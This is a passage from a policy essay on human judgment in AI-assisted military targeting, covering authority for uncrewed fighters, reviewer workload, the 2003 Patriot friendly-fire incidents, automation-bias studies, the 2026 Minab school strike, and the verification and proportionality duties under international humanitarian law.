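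The second variable is the complexity of the system, meaning what it can sense, report and do. An aircraft with several sensors and a wide range of manoeuvres is more useful, but its mistakes can have larger effects. It should therefore report a confidence level for each observation, along with which sensor made it, when and from where. A single radar return from 40 seconds ago and a steady track from two sensors should look different on the pilot's display. The controls matter too, and Hurley criticises the current use of separate tablets to direct CCAs because they draw the pilot's attention away from the main cockpit displays.

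Operating conditions are the third variable. They include the weather, the political situation, the rules in force and how closely the mission depends on other units. A ground attack raises questions about nearby civilians and the direction of approach, while air combat depends more on the positions of both sides and on identifying the aircraft involved. An air force might reasonably let the same aircraft and crew do more over a test range than over a busy strait.

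Hurley offers no formula for combining the variables, and probably none would be credible. The proposal is most useful for making planners go through the actions one by one. It has two weak points. First, letting the operator decide when to fire suits open war better than a crisis. Shooting down a foreign patrol aircraft has effects far beyond the immediate fight, so by the proposal's own test a more senior person should hold that authority unless someone is under attack.

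The other problem is timing. Where planners have kept control of the schedule, Hurley wants the aircraft to be able to override the operator's input. That is reasonable if a pilot tries to attack early, but dangerous if the pilot has just seen an airliner behind the target and wants to wait. Requirements should ensure that any authorised person can delay or stop an attack, whatever the schedule.

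### A table of authority for one mission

Suppose one crewed fighter and two CCAs are protecting tankers near a border during a crisis that has not become a war. The table below applies the proposal to that mission, with the two changes just described. It also adds a border gap and a time limit on clearance. The figures are only illustrations.

| Decision | Planners, before take-off | Pilot, in flight | Uncrewed aircraft |
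|---|---|---|---|
| Where to fly | Set the patrol area, with a 20-mile gap from the border | Moves the aircraft within the area | Keeps to the area and warns the pilot near its edge |
| Radar and jamming | List the permitted transmissions; require senior approval for jamming | May silence any transmission | Transmits only what the list permits |
| Timing | Fix the schedule and approve any earlier attack | May always delay | Warns if it will be late |
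| Risk | Set the losses the mission may accept | May withdraw sooner | Reports damage and losses; withdraws at the limit |
| Identifying a contact | State what evidence is enough | Weighs the evidence | Tracks the contact and reports data with its age and confidence |
| Declaring it hostile | Define hostile acts; require senior approval except in self-defence | Declares one specific track hostile | None |
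| Clearance to fire | Set the permitted weapons and area | Clears one track for 30 seconds | Fires only at that track, within that time |
| Losing the track | Set how long a gap cancels the clearance | Confirms the identity again and gives new clearance | Locks its weapons and reports the loss |
| Stopping an attack | May order it at any time | May order it at any time | Complies and confirms |

A table like this raises questions that general principles leave open, such as whether an attack on an empty CCA permits the pilot to return fire in self-defence. If planners don't decide this in advance, a pilot will have to decide it in seconds. Testers can also use the table, by trying to make the aircraft depart from the behaviour described in each entry of the last column.

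### Whether approval amounts to judgment

Giving people the authority to approve an attack does not give them the means to judge it. Time is the easiest part to check:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

With 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 20 reviewers on duty throughout, each target gets 20 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 minutes of reviewer time. With two reviewers, that falls to 2.9 minutes.

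Both figures are upper limits because they leave out time for meals, briefings and waiting for images to load. If two people have to check each target, the 28.8 minutes fall to 14.4. If half the day's targets arrive within four hours, the 20 reviewers have 9.6 minutes for each of those, even though the daily average is the same.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the reduction may be in clerical work that does not need replacing. But some of those 2,000 people would have had a chance to notice that something was wrong, so a smaller staff has to deliberately create other opportunities to catch problems.

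Producing targets faster can also erode restraint, even when every target is lawful. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with software that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many. The law does not require armed forces to attack every lawful target, and they have often held back because they could not find or strike them all. Software can remove that limit without anyone deciding to be less restrained. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and notes that states in a bitter war might cause as much destruction without the software.

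Planners can restore a limit by solving the formula for the number of targets. If a proper check takes 30 minutes and five reviewers are on duty around the clock, they can check 5 × 24 × 60 ÷ 30 = 240 targets a day. A commander who wants to approve more must add reviewers or accept a weaker check, and should sign for that choice.

Reviewers need independent information as well as time. A few more minutes would not have protected the girls' school in Minab, Iran, if reviewers had spent them rereading the same out-of-date record. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike. An ally supplied both the model and the intelligence, the screen shows a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. In one of the article's draft procedures, the operator reads out the recommendation,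 its confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data. Others require a second approver for riskier strikes and a later review.

In the most useful of the drafts, the legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI. Reading "0.94" aloud may slow people down, but they still will not know whether the number is right. If all the evidence came through the AI, the answer is no, and the strike should normally wait.

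Reviewers may also never see the better options. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, from a "triage trap", in which the workflow has removed some options before the commander sees them. Asking the commander to think harder about the targets on the screen does little to address those omissions. A programme can let reviewers search the discarded candidates and have someone regularly check a sample of them.

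The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that "the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling" it. An exercise can show which of these a system is doing. Testers mix wrong recommendations in with sound ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. If reviewers approve 98% of the sound recommendations and 97% of the wrong ones, their review adds almost nothing, even if they formally make the decision.

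### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented example of human approval failing in this way is Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, people authorised two Patriot launches that brought down two allied aircraft and killed all three people on board.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path matched the programmed criteria. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, and they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew saw a symbol showing a missile coming straight at them and had about one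 minute to decide whether to fire.

They had little to check it against. The battery sent an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No answer came, probably because the Tornado's IFF had lost power without alerting the aircrew. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted type of challenge because nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have full information about nearby aircraft.

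The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement, and US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would have been the right choice, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

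On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. It reported the track to a coordination centre, which made the same mistake, and then a second battery did too. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) quotes an official summary that the operators became "increasingly confident" as their reports agreed. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lt. Nathan White. Agreement among three crews is much weaker evidence when all three use the same kind of equipment and can make the same error.

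The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and poorly matched to the war. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amounted to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. A requirement for identification software should therefore state what share of its hostile labels may be wrong in the air traffic where it will be used.

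Other people could have prevented the shootdowns before the decision reached the crews. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that earlier tests had revealed the classification problem, but developers had not fully fixed it and operators' training did not cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them through rote drills. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

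The official recommendations dealt with both the machine and the people. The Defense Science Board called for working IFF, better sharing of the air picture, safe return corridors and more operator control over major actions. It also wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios that included surprises, Hawley notes. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted each aircraft's IFF tested after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way it could fail. Several of these sensible measures would have helped even with the same amount of automation.

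Giving people more control does not guarantee better decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army helicopters to identify them by eye, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. A human check is valuable when the person has good information that could expose the machine's error, but these cases show that the person's judgment can also be wrong.

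### Experiments on automation bias

In experiments, people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing.

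In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for other differences. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the difference between AI and human advisers was not significant. These results are encouraging, but a short survey for a few bonus points is very different from a minute in a Patriot control station.

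The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so they seem to include trials where cadets were already right and had no reason to switch.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an experimental study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a military targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The study found no automation bias, but it mainly compared willingness to approve strikes, which does not establish how often participants would catch a wrong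 target.

A third study points the other way. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulated drone experiments in which 558 participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants made a choice, heard a robot's unreliable advice and then chose again. According to UC Merced's summary, their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers. They had seen pictures of children and of damage from drone strikes beforehand, and they appeared to take the task seriously.

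The studies used different participants and tasks, so comparing them directly is risky, but their results are compatible. The cadets could compare the advice with an aircraft's visible shape and usually resisted it when it was wrong. Holbrook's participants were uncertain and had much less evidence to judge by, which was closer to the position of the Patriot crew in Kuwait. Programmes should therefore put at least as much effort into giving operators independent evidence as into warning them about automation bias.

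Better software could make the problem worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 5,000 correct labels has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Training therefore needs occasional planted errors, even when the real system rarely makes any.

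### When there is no time to ask

In some kinds of defence, a rule requiring a person to approve every shot would get people killed. If 20 missiles will hit a base in one minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the operator can approve only six. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the kind of automatic design it criticised in Iraq.

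Commanders can make the decision earlier, when they still have time to think. For example, a commander could authorise a battery to fire automatically for the next two hours at objects falling towards the base on a ballistic path, faster than any aircraft can fly. The battery itself would have to enforce those limits, and an operator would watch and be able to stop it. Directive 3000.09 already sets looser rules for supervised defences of this kind than for other autonomous weapons.

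This preserves human judgment only if people examine the limits as carefully as they would a target. The criteria that the Tornado met worked much like permission given in advance, and nobody had adjusted them for Iraq or for the allied aircraft returning each night. Before signing, a commander should see how often recorded friendly flights would have met the criteria. The permission should also end early if the facts behind it change, for example when allied aircraft are due to return through the area.

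The argument from speed is much weaker for a CCA on patrol near a border. The contact may have a crew, its intentions may be unclear, and if waiting turns out to be a mistake, the air force may lose only an uncrewed aircraft. A pilot protecting a tanker has less freedom to wait because the tanker has people on board.

A battery that sometimes needs automatic fire does not need it all the time. If each of the nine missile engagements in Iraq had required ten minutes of automatic operation, the total would have been 90 minutes out of 720 hours. For the rest of the month, crews could have taken longer to assess each track. Switching modes depends on early warning and a reliable link to headquarters, but the battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment.

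## Verifying the target

Reviewers depend on the information they receive. To protect its quality, the law requires both the people who plan an attack and those who approve it to verify the target.

### What the duty requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the duty still applies to it as customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding.

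How much verification is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. A pilot under attack may get only one look at a contact. Staff planning to hit a building that has stood in the same place for decades can study recent photographs, search public maps and ask another agency, so the law requires far more checking from them.

Under Article 52, a target must be a military objective "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a classification that was correct ten years ago is not enough. If planners doubt whether a school is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not. American practice accepts an attack made in the reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful, which gives some protection to commanders who make honest mistakes. But a belief is hard to call reasonable if nobody checked it against evidence that was easy to get.

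Commanders who order long-range strikes mostly depend on intelligence that others gathered, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes that they must still assess its reliability. The article also cites the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign held that commanders need an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. The duty therefore includes maintaining target databases long before anyone plans a particular strike.

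Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty now extends to software, so if a model filters or classifies the intelligence, checking the target includes checking whether the model is reliable. Nobody can expect a commander to audit a neural network during a war, but the office that buys the system can test it beforehand and tell commanders how often the model is wrong about a given type of object in given conditions, and how old its information may be.

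Legal review needs independent evidence too. Just Security points out that a military lawyer working from an outdated classification would not have found the error.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink.

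Anyone with satellite pictures could have followed the change. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and reports that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had also maintained an online presence for years.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the American military's target records, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that entry to set the coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times,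 but nobody corrected the entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the building had been separated from the base. Their age would then explain only part of the mistake, because they should already have shown a school. Nobody looked at them closely, or nobody asked whether the building still belonged to the base.

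The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45, during morning lessons. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the next missile hit that room. Just Security reports three impacts, while a UN fact-finding mission reports two missiles. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. If the mission is right, the weapons worked properly and the error was in choosing the target.

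Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) attributes the lowest figure to Minab's prosecutor. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Early American news reports, such as one from Michigan Public (2026), put the toll at 165 or more, and the law professor Rebecca Crootof later wrote of at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. The UN figure is probably the best to use because it comes from an outside investigation and nearly matches the prosecutor's.

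### The American investigation

President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran" but offered no evidence, ProPublica reported. Within days, news organisations learned that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the delay since then on the need to examine failures going back years and several layers of possible missteps.

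Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "mistakes are made". By early July the government had still not directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later that month, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

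The UN mission reported in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission called the failure reckless and the attack a war crime. Just Security, treating the strike as a targeting error, agrees that planners probably breached the duty to verify but doubts that a mistake over an old record would meet the higher standard for a war crime.

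In October 2026, the news site Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* that the Pentagon intended to hold back its report until after the midterm elections. Representative Jason Crow had asked Defense Secretary Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. No findings had been published by early December, after the elections.

### What is established and what is inferred

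Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), gave the most detail about Maven. They said military records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, Maven included it among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. The table sorts the main claims by the strength of the evidence.

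| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The building had been a school for about ten years | Satellite images and the school's online presence | Established |
| American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it | Fragments, video from the adjacent base, Cooper's testimony, the UN's findings; no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks | Established for practical purposes, though Washington has not formally accepted responsibility |
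| The target record was out of date | Several news organisations' accounts of the preliminary inquiry | Very likely |
| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the internal review, speaking to Bloomberg | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | The same people | Plausible, but partly a judgment |
| A slower campaign would have spared the school | No direct evidence | Inference |

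*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ynet, reports the UN mission's finding that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both this finding and the account of the old record could be true, since a report of a commander would seem more believable about a building already listed as military. If both are true, updating the record would have removed only one of two errors, and somebody would still have needed to check the report about the commander. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

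### Whether the pace or the database was to blame

Those who blame the pace point first to the volume of work. Palantir's Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. By one count, American and Israeli forces hit nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days. Another count put the number in the first days above 3,000.

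EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school site before the strike, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Even reports that blame the old data attribute the missing recheck partly to the rush of the opening phase. On this view, an entry that an analyst might have doubted in an old database would have looked more convincing as a recommendation from Maven, a modern system that combines many sources.

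The opposing view is that people had let the record become inaccurate years before Maven used it. The preliminary inquiry reportedly described the mistake as a "human error". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a series of American errors, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

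Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to fill the jobs.

The evidence for the database failure is stronger. The earlier cases show that people can make this kind of mistake without AI, and a slower Maven working from the same entry would still have had the school on its list. More time might not have helped, since staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the record. But this doesn't rule out that Maven played a part on 28 February. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that a human made the final call, but that does little to settle Maven's role because the main criticism is about what that person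 saw.

Pace more clearly affects the number of such mistakes. Suppose 1% of the sites in a database have changed use since they were last checked. A staff that works through 100 sites a day will put forward about one wrong target, and a staff with software that recommends 1,000 a day will put forward about ten. Semafor rejects the idea that AI caused this strike but warns that automation could repeat deadly errors on a large scale. To keep the number of wrong targets constant, an air force that works ten times faster needs records with a tenth of the errors, or a check that catches 90% of them.

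The school was a fixed building in a place the United States could photograph, and a computer can compare its coordinates with a public map in well under a second. A fair objection is that hindsight makes this check look easier than it was. The journalists who identified the school from public sources were examining one building after everyone knew it mattered, while the staff had thousands to consider. That objection would carry more weight if the target had been a moving launcher. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the reliance on old intelligence as evidence that American forces did not take all feasible precautions.

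### Lavender in Gaza

A similar dispute arose earlier over a system that identified people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported on software called Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong. They also said they often spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

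The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the legal definition.

If 10% of 37,000 identifications were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Whether they stayed on it depends on what the analysts did. The two accounts conflict on this, and outsiders have no published log they can use to resolve the conflict. Checking is also harder than at Minab. A recent photograph can show a playground but not whether a man belongs to an armed group, so a second check has to rely on other intelligence, which may come from the same phone records or informants as the first.

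### When most contacts are harmless

The Patriot crews in Iraq worked under a sky in which almost everything was friendly, and an uncrewed fighter on patrol would face much the same problem. Suppose its software assesses 10,000 contacts over several months, and 50 of them are hostile. The software flags 99% of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

correct flags = 50 × 0.99 = 49.5

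false alarms = 9,950 × 0.01 = 99.5

share of flags that are hostile = 49.5 ÷ (49.5 + 99.5) = 33%

The software flags about 149 contacts, and only a third of them are hostile. A pilot who had heard that it was "99% accurate" might reasonably expect most of them to be hostile. The false alarms come from the 9,950 harmless contacts, because even 1% of that group is more than the total number of hostile aircraft.

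Now suppose that a different sensor, with the same error rates but independent of the first, checks the 149 flagged contacts. It confirms 49 of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags only about one of the harmless ones, so 98% of the contacts flagged by both sensors are hostile. The second check also raises the average number of hostile contacts missed from half a contact to about one. A patrol near a border can probably accept that to avoid shooting at around 98 harmless aircraft, but a battery defending a base against missiles might not.

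The improvement depends almost entirely on the second check being independent of the first. The Patriot crews near Karbala lacked that independence when they confirmed each other's mistake. In every case in the table, the second check is assumed to confirm 99% of the hostile contacts that reach it. The cases differ only in how many of the first check's false alarms the second check repeats.

| False alarms repeated by the second check | Harmless contacts that pass both | Share of confirmed contacts that are hostile |
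|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 98% |
| 10% | 10 | 83% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 100% (same data, same errors) | 99.5 | 33% |

Engineers can measure this overlap by running both checks on a large set of contacts known to be harmless. If the first check wrongly flags 100 and the second repeats 20 of those mistakes, the overlap is 20%. With that overlap, about 71% of the confirmed contacts in the patrol example would be hostile. Products from different companies can still make many of the same mistakes if their makers trained them on the same pictures. A radar and a camera are more likely to fail for different reasons.

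A buyer learns much less from a single accuracy figure. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The models have changed since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. They also do not separate missed targets from false alarms. If 50 of 10,000 contacts were hostile, software that labelled every contact harmless would be 99.5% accurate but miss all 50. An analyst who was right 84% of the time about both hostile and harmless contacts would flag 42 hostile contacts and 1,592 harmless ones, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct.

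The same reasoning applies to the changes after Minab. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target records with services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. That comparison could have identified the school because it uses outside information, whereas an AI that checked only the DIA's own records would probably have missed it.

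### Requirements for verification

A programme can turn the duty to verify into four requirements. The figures here are illustrations.

Every target record should give the date someone last observed the object, separately from the date someone last edited the entry. Otherwise an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake can make a ten-year-old observation look new. Once the observation passes an age limit, such as 90 days for a building, the software should stop recommending the target until someone has looked again. For 10,000 buildings, that means about 111 checks a day. At half an hour each, seven analysts working eight-hour shifts could do them, so workload is a weak reason for leaving fixed targets unchecked. A contact in the air needs a much shorter limit, perhaps ten seconds, because another aircraft can cross its path.

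Someone should also recheck the target shortly before the attack, using evidence that did not come from the original record. The reviewer should have to answer a specific question, such as what the building is used for today, instead of confirming the existing label. American doctrine already includes target vetting, which tests the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is optional and that it is unclear whether Central Command used it for the Iranian targets. Vetting should be compulsory for planned strikes. If several weapons are to hit one site and the timing allows, the crew should look at the site again between impacts. Just Security raises the possibility that nobody did so at Minab.

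The software should automatically block any recommendation to strike a site on a list of protected places, such as schools, hospitals and places of worship. Staff should compile the list from sources outside the target database, including public maps, government registers and aid organisations, because a list drawn from the DIA's records would have left out the school. In air combat, live data on civil flights and airways would serve the same purpose. A school can lose its protection if an enemy fights from it, so a named officer should be able to lift the block on current evidence. No list will be complete, so the software must never treat a site's absence from the list as evidence that the site is military.

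Finally, the system should trace each identification to the original observation and record which sensor or person made it, when, and which software has processed it since. The display should count reports that come from the same observation as one source. Testers can check this by planting a false entry in a practice database, letting it spread through several reports, and seeing whether the reviewer's screen shows one source or several. They can also plant buildings that have changed use. If they plant 299 and the process stops every one, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% would get through in similar conditions. After a real strike, investigators could use the same log to see whether the software recommended the site, how old the evidence was, and what the reviewer opened before approving the strike.

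## Writing proportionality as a requirement

Families may live next door to a correctly identified target. The law permits some attacks that will harm them and prohibits others. A programme has to turn this proportionality rule into a requirement that software can support and testers can check.

### The rule and its terms

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, planners must not launch such an attack, and whoever controls an attack already under way must cancel or suspend it if the expected harm becomes excessive. The rule also binds countries outside the treaty as customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross found that it applies both in wars between states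 and in other armed conflicts.

Expected harm means harm that planners could reasonably foresee, which can include harm to people well beyond the reach of the blast. The philosopher Zając (2023) gives the example of a strike on a bridge that also damages the power station beside it. The city loses electricity for several days, phones run out of charge, and some people die of treatable illnesses because they cannot call an ambulance. Zając counts those deaths as expected harm, although some lawyers would not. A programme has to decide whether to count such deaths before engineers build the software, because a model that simulates only blast and fragments will leave them out.

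The anticipated military advantage must be concrete and direct, which rules out vague or speculative gains. It usually means ground gained or enemy forces weakened, and its size depends on the commander's plan. A single tank may matter little until it blocks a road that a major offensive is about to use. Software that recognises tanks cannot determine a tank's military value from the image.

No treaty defines "excessive", but the term is relative to the military advantage. Extensive civilian deaths can be lawful if the advantage is very large, and even one death can be unlawful if it is trivial. Zając discusses an American captain who came under fire with two wounded soldiers to evacuate. After trying other ways to clear a building, the captain fired missiles into it despite knowing that a mother and child were inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that an army should weigh its soldiers'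 lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equally. If the two soldiers would otherwise have died, that rule allows the captain's choice, but it would not have done so had the building held two mothers and four children. This comparison is possible because there are lives on both sides, whereas a commander who destroys a radar can rarely say how many lives that saved.

Engineers may want to express proportionality as a grid. J. D. Wright, for example, rates both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial and gives guidance for each of the nine combinations. A grid can help staff compare their reasoning, but someone still has to decide what "moderate" means.

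Borderline cases also require a decision about who gets the benefit of the doubt. Lawyers commonly read the rule as prohibiting an attack only if the harm clearly outweighs the advantage. The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that forces should hold back unless the attack is clearly proportionate. A programme can adopt Haque's standard as policy without waiting for the law to change. It seems the better default for software, because the software then refers doubtful cases to a person instead of letting the attack go ahead.

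### How a collateral damage estimate works

One detailed public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that later versions have replaced. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a version from July 2024 but still covers the same five levels of analysis, so the basic method has probably changed little, though its figures may have changed. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands also use the course, as does a NATO school.

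An analyst starts at level 1, the crudest and most cautious check, by drawing a boundary around the target wide enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. The analyst then looks for civilian objects inside it, using recent images and a list of protected sites. In 2015 that list had to be kept in MIDB, the database that wrongly listed the Minab school as military. If nothing civilian lies inside the boundary, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop.

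Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, and the boundary usually shrinks as the plan becomes more specific. The analyst considers guided weapons in general at level 2 and the particular weapon at level 3. At level 4, the weapon has to burst underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. Each level adds restrictions on the attack, which can make it riskier for the crew or less likely to succeed. The analyst doesn't estimate how many people the strike would hurt until level 5.

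The boundary has to allow for poor aim as well as explosive power. Analysts combine the weapon's own error with the error in the target's recorded position:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Errors of 6 and 8 metres give a combined error of 10 metres. The published radius for each weapon covers both this error and the reach of its blast or fragments.

Analysts estimate casualties by, in effect, multiplying the number of people likely to be present by a factor for the weapon's effects. The number of people often comes from tables of population density for that type of building by day and by night. If the tables imply ten people in a house at night and the factor is 0.5, the estimate is five casualties. If displaced relatives have moved in and 30 people are asleep there, the same calculation with the correct number gives 15. The original estimate is then too low even if the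 model of the explosion is excellent.

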